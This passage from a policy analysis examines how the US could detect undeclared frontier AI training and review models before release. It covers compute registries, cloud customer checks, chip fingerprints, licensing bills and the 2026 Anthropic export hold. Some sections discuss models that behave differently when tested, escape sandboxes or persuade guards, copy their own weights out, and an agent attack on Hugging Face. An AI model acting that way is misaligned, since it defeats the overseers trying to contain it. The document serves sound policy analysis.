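The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that building location checks into chips would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that signal-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. Both are advocacy groups, and the risks depend on how the checks are designed. A mechanism that can only answer a location request gives attackers less to exploit than one that also lets outsiders change how the chip operates.

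The bill may also allow weak checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version lists "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any mechanism. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection to predictable audits doesn't require any, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming has time to prepare.

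Without tracking, large numbers of chips can go missing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were equivalent to H100s and their owners could bring them together, they would be enough for about 15 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 100 days.

All this effort concerns chips that leave the United States. If the example company trained its undeclared model in Texas on chips it had bought legally, the Chip Security Act would not require those chips to report anything. An authority looking for undeclared training within the country would need a domestic registry. This would be simpler to run than a system for catching smugglers, but it would cover many more law-abiding owners.

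### Asking who is renting

A developer that rents its chips never appears in a register of owners. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check large customers as banks do. The process would begin before a customer's use reached a set amount of computation. The provider would then:

- identify the customer, its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it
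- check those details against official registers and ask what the computation is for
- watch for changes, such as a sudden increase in use or activity that looks like training when the customer had described something else
- report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, and keep records of whom it served or refused

Providers bill by the hour, so they already have most of the information needed to tell whether a customer has crossed the threshold. Ten million hours on H100s would amount to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or about 1.4 × 10^25 at 40 per cent efficiency. The provider may not know the efficiency, so it should report any customer whose total at full speed would exceed the threshold and let the customer explain.

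Learning what the customer is doing is harder. Providers promise privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of chips, how they are networked and how many hours they are used, which tend to differ between training a model and running one. This preserves privacy but gives officials only a reason to ask questions, because running a popular model can also keep thousands of chips busy.

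Bank reporting rules ran into two problems that could also affect rules for reporting AI training. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also began splitting up transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which Congress later made a crime. A developer could likewise divide its work among several cloud companies so that none of them would see the total. Egan and Heim want these companies to share information but note that antitrust law may restrict this. If the companies instead sent their figures to a government office that added them up, they would avoid some of that difficulty.

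The largest developers may not need to rent computing power. Egan and Heim leave open whether their scheme should cover companies' own data centres, but it would need to cover them if the aim were to find undeclared superintelligence. Otherwise a start-up that rented its chips would face checks that a large company using its own could avoid. Egan and Heim also suggest confirming that every customer is a genuine legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself.

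The United States adopted part of this approach in November 2026. A rule on remote access from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions.

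The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 of them. They would perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent efficiency, which makes the limit far stricter than California's threshold of 10^26. The rule also counts linked data centres together.

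Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago if it starts using them for a restricted customer.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports that the bill passed the House in January but had not passed the Senate by 17 November. The bureau now says the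 restriction has existed since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports sceptically. A data centre that relied on the old advice would have a good argument in court.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That might help providers that already want to report a customer, but careless ones could ignore it.

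These measures depend on the customer's nationality. A company headquartered and owned in California could rent 29,000 chips for an undeclared run without triggering any of them, even though a dangerous system would be no safer if Americans built it.

### Inspecting the data centre

An inspector at a data centre can count the machines and read the electricity meter to get an upper limit on how much computation the site has performed. The wiring may suggest whether the chips were set up to work together. But none of this shows which model the chips trained, so Shavit proposes making them keep a record.

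At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. The software would also calculate a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that anyone with the copy can recompute but that nobody can practically use to reconstruct it. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and saved versions of the model.

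The inspector would later choose chips at random, visit them or have them brought to a neutral site, and confirm their serial numbers. The inspector would then check the chips for signs of tampering and read their fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a transcript that explains it. A chip used in an undeclared run would hold a fingerprint that no accurate transcript of a declared run could explain.

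Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a hidden run used a share *q* of the developer's chips and each of those had a 95 per cent chance of holding a useful fingerprint, the chance of catching the run with *n* random inspections would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.95*q*)^*n*

Shavit gives the example of a developer with 100,000 H100s carrying out a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the run were spread over a year at full speed, it would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the total, and inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. At 40 per cent efficiency, the run would occupy about 10,000 chips, and inspecting about 23 would be enough. Smaller runs are much harder to find. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP at full speed, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year.

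Fingerprints from before a run passes the legal limit can't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only of runs that reach twice the limit. To catch a run at the limit itself, inspectors would have to search for runs half as large, which would take about twice as many inspections.

Transcripts are harder to check. Rerunning all the training would take as much computation as the original, and the result might not match exactly because of small differences between machines. Developers would also refuse to hand over their data and finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several possible checks, including rerunning only part of the work, recording network traffic with dedicated devices, and using sensors to estimate how much computation a site performs. It also devotes a chapter to open problems,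 so an inspector could not use the method next year.

Older chips may lack the necessary security features, and owners with unlimited physical access can defeat the electronic protections of newer ones. Shavit therefore wants inspectors to examine chips in person. The same hardware is also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt.

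For now, people may be a better source of information about undeclared training than machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes checks based on personnel and discusses whistleblower programmes. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a programme for reporting chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A similar programme for reporting undeclared training would be cheap, and it would work even if the company owned its chips and trained in its own country.

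| Tool | What it can show | Main gap | State in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Older and smuggled chips | Proposal |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing | Nvidia will require software from some foreign customers; bill not yet passed |
| Cloud-customer check | Who is renting large amounts of computation | Companies with their own data centres | Commerce rule in force for customers linked to certain countries |
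| Data-centre inspection | Number of chips, wiring and signs of tampering | Past use, unless chips keep records | An option for exported chips in the Chip Security Act |
| Training records | Whether the developer's account fits the chips' records | Confidentiality, and telling training from other work | Research |

### Whether anyone could build it in secret

In the early debate about regulation, James Miller and John McGinnis argued that AGI would be easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, which require substantial infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that leading research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect.

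The growth of training runs since then has strengthened the reply. Sotala and Yampolskiy put the speed of the fastest supercomputer in November 2012 at about 10^16 operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 300 years at that speed, although the comparison is rough because supercomputer rankings use more precise arithmetic than AI training does. A developer now needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to finish such a run in 100 days. Miller and McGinnis did not foresee that AI development would require so much hardware.

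In one respect, the nuclear comparison supports those who doubt that undeclared training can be found. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, as Shavit notes, but an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. A chip holds no such evidence of its past work unless something recorded that work. The smuggling of hundreds of thousands of chips also suggests that an investment can be large enough to show up in an estimate and still be very hard to locate.

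Undeclared training will become harder to find as it needs less compute. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 29,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 after three years. Those chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary data centres. Chips three times as fast would cut the number to about 360.

Spreading a run over several sites also makes each one less conspicuous. Ten sites with 2,900 H100s each would draw about four megawatts apiece. The chips would still have to exchange large amounts of data, so somebody would have to supply the connections. The law should count linked sites together, as the Commerce rule does. Inspections get harder, though, if several companies each contribute a few chips to one run, because an inspector who checks only one company is unlikely to find it. Shavit proposes treating all owners as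 a single pool, which takes many more inspections.

For the next few years, an authority with a good registry could probably find a frontier run by an unknown group. It would have more trouble finding an undeclared run at a company already known to have 100,000 chips. The company would only have to describe the work as something else, without hiding its buildings or electricity use. This case got little attention in the secrecy debate, but it is probably the most important one for a superintelligence law.

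### Models that anyone can download

Someone who starts from an open-weight model avoids leaving most of these traces, because the developer has already done the large training run. Suppose a developer publishes the 49-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The original training would have taken about 170,000 chip-days on H100s. Training the model on another billion tokens would take less than nine chip-days, so one server with eight chips could finish in about a day.

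No registry, electricity meter or cloud report would reveal a small amount of extra training on an existing model. Such training may remove safeguards or strengthen a dangerous skill that the model already has, though it will not turn a mediocre model into a superintelligent one. Shavit accepts that his system could not detect it. The system also could not detect copying, so if an illegal run produced a dangerous model, people could share its parameters and run them on consumer hardware.

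Large-scale use would still be visible. Anyone running a million copies of a downloaded model would need a data centre, and the cloud provider could ask about it. Egan and Heim's scheme concentrates on training and leaves out use, but a law meant to restrict deployment should include use, with a separate threshold.

Export law has meanwhile loosened. The November rule removed a control on exporting the weights, or parameters, of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden-era rule that contained this control had never been enforced. Even a strict control can only work before the weights are published, while there is one developer to inspect and one set of files to protect.

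### Surveillance and machine inspectors

Critics of monitoring fear that a search for hidden AI projects would become mass surveillance. Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed that far-reaching surveillance was ethically problematic and doubted that the public would accept it if AI risk were the only reason for it. Mark Walker, whose work they reviewed, argued that people would sabotage a system that violated their privacy too much.

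The comparison is exaggerated at today's scale. Very few organisations can rent or own 29,000 advanced chips, and asking them how they use the chips is more like inspecting a chemical plant than reading people's email. The cloud checks that Egan and Heim propose don't require providers to read customers' code or data.

The details can still be intrusive. Egan and Heim's list includes directors' home addresses and nationalities, and it treats senior managers' current ties to research institutions in a "country of concern" as a possible sign of risk. A Chinese-born scientist running a legitimate company might face suspicion for reasons unrelated to the model. Compliance also gets expensive when a scheme covers many people. They cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

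The objection will get stronger as training gets cheaper, because a threshold lowered to keep pace would eventually cover personal computers. Shavit rules out monitoring those as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", even though this leaves some dangerous work undetected. Legislators should set a minimum threshold in the law, so that officials cannot lower it far enough to monitor ordinary people.

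Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a suggestion by Carl Shulman that states use machine intelligences to inspect one another. These inspectors could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but could communicate only information about treaty violations. The same idea could work inside one country. A program could read every training record in a data centre and report to the regulator only which runs broke the law.

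This would answer the strongest objection from developers, who do not want officials holding their data and methods. But the program would make mistakes. Suppose it examined 100,000 computing jobs a year, two of which broke the rules, and that it caught both but wrongly flagged one lawful job in a thousand. The regulator would receive about 100 false alarms along with the two violations, and would have to look at confidential records to tell them apart. A court would want to see those records too, because no judge should convict a company based on a program's output without seeing the evidence behind it. The program would therefore keep a developer's records secret only until it flagged one of the developer's jobs.

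Both sides would also have to trust the program. The developer would worry that it leaked secrets, and the regulator would worry that the developer had found a way to fool it. METR's AI assistants made errors when they read the OpenAI transcripts, and a more capable inspector might itself need supervision. Shavit's fingerprints are a more modest way to limit disclosure. They keep the model's contents hidden until someone asks the developer to account for the fingerprints, and the chip that produces them does not have to determine whether anyone broke the law.

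## Government review and approval before release

An official who has found a model and read its test results may still have no say in whether the developer releases it. Under pre-release approval, the developer could not deploy the model until a government body permitted it. American law does not require this for AI, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same effect by using export law against two Anthropic models.

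A complete review has five steps. The developer submits the model, usually with its own test results, and examiners test it within a set time. They then decide whether the model meets a standard. If it does, they may attach conditions to the approval, such as a filter on questions about pathogens or a limit on who can use the model. If it doesn't, the developer can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.

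A voluntary scheme may include little more than the first two steps. A stronger scheme requires the testing but lets the developer decide whether to release the system. The strongest makes it illegal to release the system without government approval.

### Voluntary testing

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a government institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. President Trump set up a more formal arrangement on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

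The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to attack computer systems. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials help choose.

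The benchmark covers only one kind of danger, hacking, so the example company's model would not qualify just for being alarmingly good at designing pathogens.

The order expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to require licensing, preclearance or permits. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who disagrees with the NSA cannot appeal under it. Even so, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

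A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign the earlier version on 21 May but decided not to because he feared it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

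The example company plans to sell its model from 20 September. If its customers are the first outsiders to get the model, a 30-day review would begin on 21 August, nearly seven weeks after the company's own engineers started using it. A 90-day review would begin on 22 June, before the company had finished its tests.

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it with several large companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

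De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle but objects to secret rules. Export regulations have used public thresholds for decades, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. Developers would then know whether the rules applied to them but could not train their models on the answers.

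### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed his order, proposes a federal law that would make testing compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It would examine what each model could do, how well its safeguards worked and what risk remained.

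CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that "mandatory" in this plan comes close to meaning "advisory". Publicity and the threat of later lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan also points out that the deadline would make the rule weakest when the agency was busiest.

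How many teams CAISI needs would depend heavily on the number of reviews. If five developers each released four covered models a year, and each review occupied one team for 30 days, CAISI would need about two teams. If each developer instead released an update every two weeks, and every update needed a full review, CAISI would need about eleven.

OpenAI wants the rules to specify which updates need a new evaluation, and that choice could largely determine whether CAISI can keep up with the evaluations. Khan says a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies funding of about $100 million a year. She expects the main shortage to be of expert staff, and the agency would have to compete with the companies it tests to hire them.

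Khan suggests a time-limited extension when the agency misses its deadline. That is a better default than automatic permission, but the law would have to limit the number of extensions. Otherwise, officials could block a model by never finishing the review.

An advantage of OpenAI's design is that no official could hold back a model for political reasons. A published warning would also have some influence, because a company that ignored it would have to explain itself to customers and, if something went wrong, perhaps to a jury.

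### Release only with permission

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a model bill for licensing AI, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency and required permits for the most worrying systems, both before training and before release. A fast track would have exempted tools with narrow uses, such as weather forecasting.

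The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced in September 2025 with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, works differently from the licensing proposals it is often grouped with. According to the bill's text on Congress.gov, the Energy Department would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part from the time it took steps to start a training run.

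The department could demand the system's code, training data and parameters, along with details of how the developer trained it. Its testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary and threats to critical infrastructure. They would have to attack the system's safeguards at least as skilfully as real criminals are likely to, and bring in independent assessors where feasible. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and develop recommendations for containing them.

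Nobody could deploy such a system without joining the programme and giving the department what it requested. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. For the example company, a year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about 18 per cent of its revenue.

But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. It sets no pass mark or deadline for them, and it includes no explicit power to refuse a release and no appeal. A developer that handed over everything could apparently release its model immediately after receiving a terrible report.

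The department might still be able to stop a release indirectly. A developer must supply whatever "materials and information" the programme needs, so officials could keep asking for more. The developer could not lawfully release the model until it had answered. That would be close to a veto, but without the written reasons and time limits that a veto should have. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly found no formal power of oversight in the bill, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation.

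Some of the definitions are also broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100 arguably qualifies.

The provisions on superintelligence would mostly prepare Congress to act. The programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, with standards, certification and licensing requirements, and then update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

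The bill is therefore better understood as a way to gather evidence for a licensing law than as one itself. The last action LegisLetter lists is the bill's referral to a committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The Sanders-Casar bill also has an approval stage, but as part of a wider ban.

| Scheme | Must the developer submit a model? | Can officials stop the release? | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
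| Order 14409 | No | No | Up to 30 days of access |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, before public release | No | Set by law; if CAISI misses it, the developer may release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Only if the developer fails to take part or supply information | None |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Yes, for the most worrying systems | Yes, by refusing a permit | Not compared here |

### Export law as a substitute

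On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the export requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

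The dispute began when Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

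Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a separate regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

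Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for treating an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. The letter also treated remote access as an export, contrary to the department's published advice. The same problem arose with the department's November rule on data centres.

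The department relaxed the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

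The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a dedicated statute. If the models had been as dangerous as the department feared, that speed would have been very valuable, and a formal licensing agency might not yet have begun its review.

The case also shows what a statute would add. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the department's concerns, so other developers could not learn from the case what to fix. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

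Export law is also a poor fit for superintelligence. It restricts transfers to foreigners, so it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally with an entirely American staff.

The hold made the voluntary framework look less voluntary, since a company has good reason to volunteer when the government has just shown that it can shut down a competitor's product. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this should not become the usual way to release models in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in practice created involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later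 reached a similar conclusion from the political left.

The hold on Fable 5 lasted until the department itself withdrew it, although another article on Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system without plausible statutory backing. A company that depends on a new model may not be able to wait for a court to rule.

### What would count as proof of safety

Even a well-drafted licensing law would need examiners who could tell whether a model was safe. Safety evaluators today can often rely on what a model is unable to do. If it cannot help a novice make a pathogen or break into a defended network, how it tends to behave matters less. Examiners could not rely on such limits for a superintelligent system, which by definition outperforms people at nearly everything, presumably including dangerous tasks. They would have to show that a system capable of enormous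 harm would not cause it, or that safeguards would reliably prevent it.

They could run a very large number of tests and look for bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a simple rule:

upper limit on *p* (with 95 per cent confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, examiners would need about three million tests without a failure. In a 30-day review, that means 100,000 tests a day. Automated testing could run that many short tasks, but not that many projects that take a model several days. A model that just met the standard and handled ten million tasks a day would still misbehave about ten times a day. If one failure could be catastrophic, the standard would have to be far stricter. The calculation also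 assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, but a model that recognises tests may not.

Examiners could instead assume that the model is hostile and test whether its restrictions hold. They might ask skilled hackers, or another AI, to try to escape from the computers where the model will run. If the attempts fail, this shows only that the restrictions can withstand those attackers. A superintelligent system would be better at escaping than any human tester, and it might persuade a guard to let it out, as Yampolskiy and Fox feared.

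Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal calculations for signs of deception. This could eventually be the best evidence, because it does not depend on how the model behaves. No one can yet read a large model completely enough to certify it. The two risks that matter most here, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, are among the main risks in OpenAI's proposal, and Khan notes that neither has an accepted measure.

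Supporters of licensing can reply that examiners could demand convincing evidence of safety from the developer, and refuse permission if it has none, without having to outthink the system. People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves, such as a mathematical proof. But a proof starts from an exact statement of what is to be proved, and there is no exact statement of what it means for a superintelligent AI to be safe.

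Opponents can answer that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that legislators who want a ban should vote for one. They are right about the effect, because an honest examiner using current methods would have to refuse the first superintelligent system. Supporters may accept that outcome, but legislators should then state it openly in the law. Otherwise, examiners will come under pressure to approve a system on weak evidence, and the public will trust the system more than if only its developer had vouched for it.

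### Danger before release

Most of the existing proposals start the review too late. The June order offers access before a model goes to trusted partners, and OpenAI's proposed evaluation would happen before public release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". The example company's engineers could therefore use their model throughout the summer without breaking any of these rules.

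A review tied to release would also never have examined the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's proposal partly covers this gap with periodic independent assessments of "highly capable internal deployments", but a model could be in use for months before it was assessed. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand information about a model during training and test it while it was in internal use, but could not forbid that use. The Center for AI Policy's training permits would let officials intervene earlier, but they would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

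A better rule would require developers to get approval, not just give notice, before letting a model work on its successor unsupervised. Developers have a strong objection, because they often have to use a model to find out whether it is dangerous. If they had to wait a month before each experiment, safety research would slow down too.

The law could exempt tests on isolated computers, but this would be safe only if the isolation worked, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated.

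### Who gains from delay

A month's delay is harder for a small company to bear than for a large one. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, a 30-day review would cost its developer about $82 million in sales. A company with several other products could absorb that loss, but a start-up with one product and monthly expenses of $20 million would have to cover those expenses while it earned nothing.

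Secret rules increase the advantage of large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the June order's framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. A company that has not seen the framework cannot easily judge whether to join.

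A high compute threshold would exempt nearly every small company. Renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs roughly $140 million, and a company that can raise that much can usually wait a month. Khan warns that the tests could still hold back start-ups trying to reach the frontier, depending on the threshold and on who pays. The government could remove much of that burden by publishing the rules and paying for a developer's first evaluation.

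The effect on foreign rivals is harder to judge. RANE argued that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Axios reported that the hold also deprived allied countries of models they were using for cyber defence. Customers who lose a service because of a letter from the US government may prefer a supplier outside its control.

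However, a short review delays sales rather than research. The example company could keep training its next model while officials examined the current one, and would fall behind only to the extent that delayed sales left it less money to spend. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also apply to foreign developers that sold covered systems in the United States. It would do little about a Chinese open-weight model that Americans could download, and nothing about sales in other countries. The argument about foreign rivals would be much stronger if the United States withheld permission indefinitely rather than for a month.

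### The power to refuse

Licensing also gives officials power they could abuse. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the voluntary order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before Lutnick sent his letter. Some observers therefore suspected that the government was targeting the company, although the timing alone does not prove it.

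Supporters can reply that the government already has this power and used it in June without published criteria. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which officials could block or reverse unsafe deployments. In a later statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it still supported such a power, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had more reason than most to oppose government vetoes, though a company of its size could cope with licensing better than a smaller rival.

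A good statute would require officials to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline and give written reasons. It would also let a company appeal quickly to a judge, because if the company waits a year for a hearing, its model may be obsolete by the time it wins. Officials could still pressure a company privately, but the company would have a standard to cite in court.

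## Limiting where advanced AI may run and what it may reach

A regulator that approves a model can attach conditions to its use. A site limit restricts the buildings where the model may run, and a network limit restricts the other computers it can reach. A user limit controls who may give it tasks, and a field-of-use limit controls what they may do with it. A deployment can meet one limit and break another. The example company could keep its model in a guarded data centre in Texas while a customer in another country uses it to operate a power grid.

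### A few guarded buildings

Under a site limit, the government licenses particular facilities to run the most capable systems and forbids running them elsewhere. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and check who goes in and out. A similar system already works for smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the live virus, and the World Health Organization inspects both. Even so, in 2014 workers clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus.

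In *Multinational AGI Consortium*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only one highly secure institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else but would not restrict narrow AI. The proposal did not address whether governments would accept this or what rules would enforce it. Altman's 2015 suggestion of air-gapped computers was milder, since any company could have built its own. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025 was stricter in another way, because it would confine any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about half a million dollars' worth at $30,000 a chip) to monitored facilities.

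The main advantage of a site limit is simpler inspection. If large clusters are legal only at listed sites, inspectors who find one elsewhere do not have to work out what it was computing. However, climate scientists who use large clusters would have to move their work to a listed site. A handful of sites would also attract thieves and saboteurs, and whoever controlled the sites would control the most powerful technology in the world.

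Inspectors can count chips, but a model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. Guards can search people for drives. To stop copies leaving over the network, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that developers cap the amount of data that can leave the site:

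days needed to copy the model = size of the parameters ÷ data allowed out per day

A cap on outgoing data is a good safeguard against model theft at a research laboratory, but it offers little protection for a popular product. Suppose a thousand researchers at a closed site each receive a million tokens of output a day, at about four bytes per token. The site then needs to let out only four gigabytes a day, so copying a one-terabyte model would take at least 250 days, even if thieves used the entire allowance. A commercial service that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day has to let out four terabytes, enough to copy the same model in six hours.

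A site limit also does little to reduce the model's influence on the outside world, because its answers still leave the site and people act on them.

### Keeping a model off the internet

Developers usually enforce a network limit with a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in which the model's actions are carried out. The sandbox may have no outside connection, or it may connect only to a short list of approved addresses. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to protect their models against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

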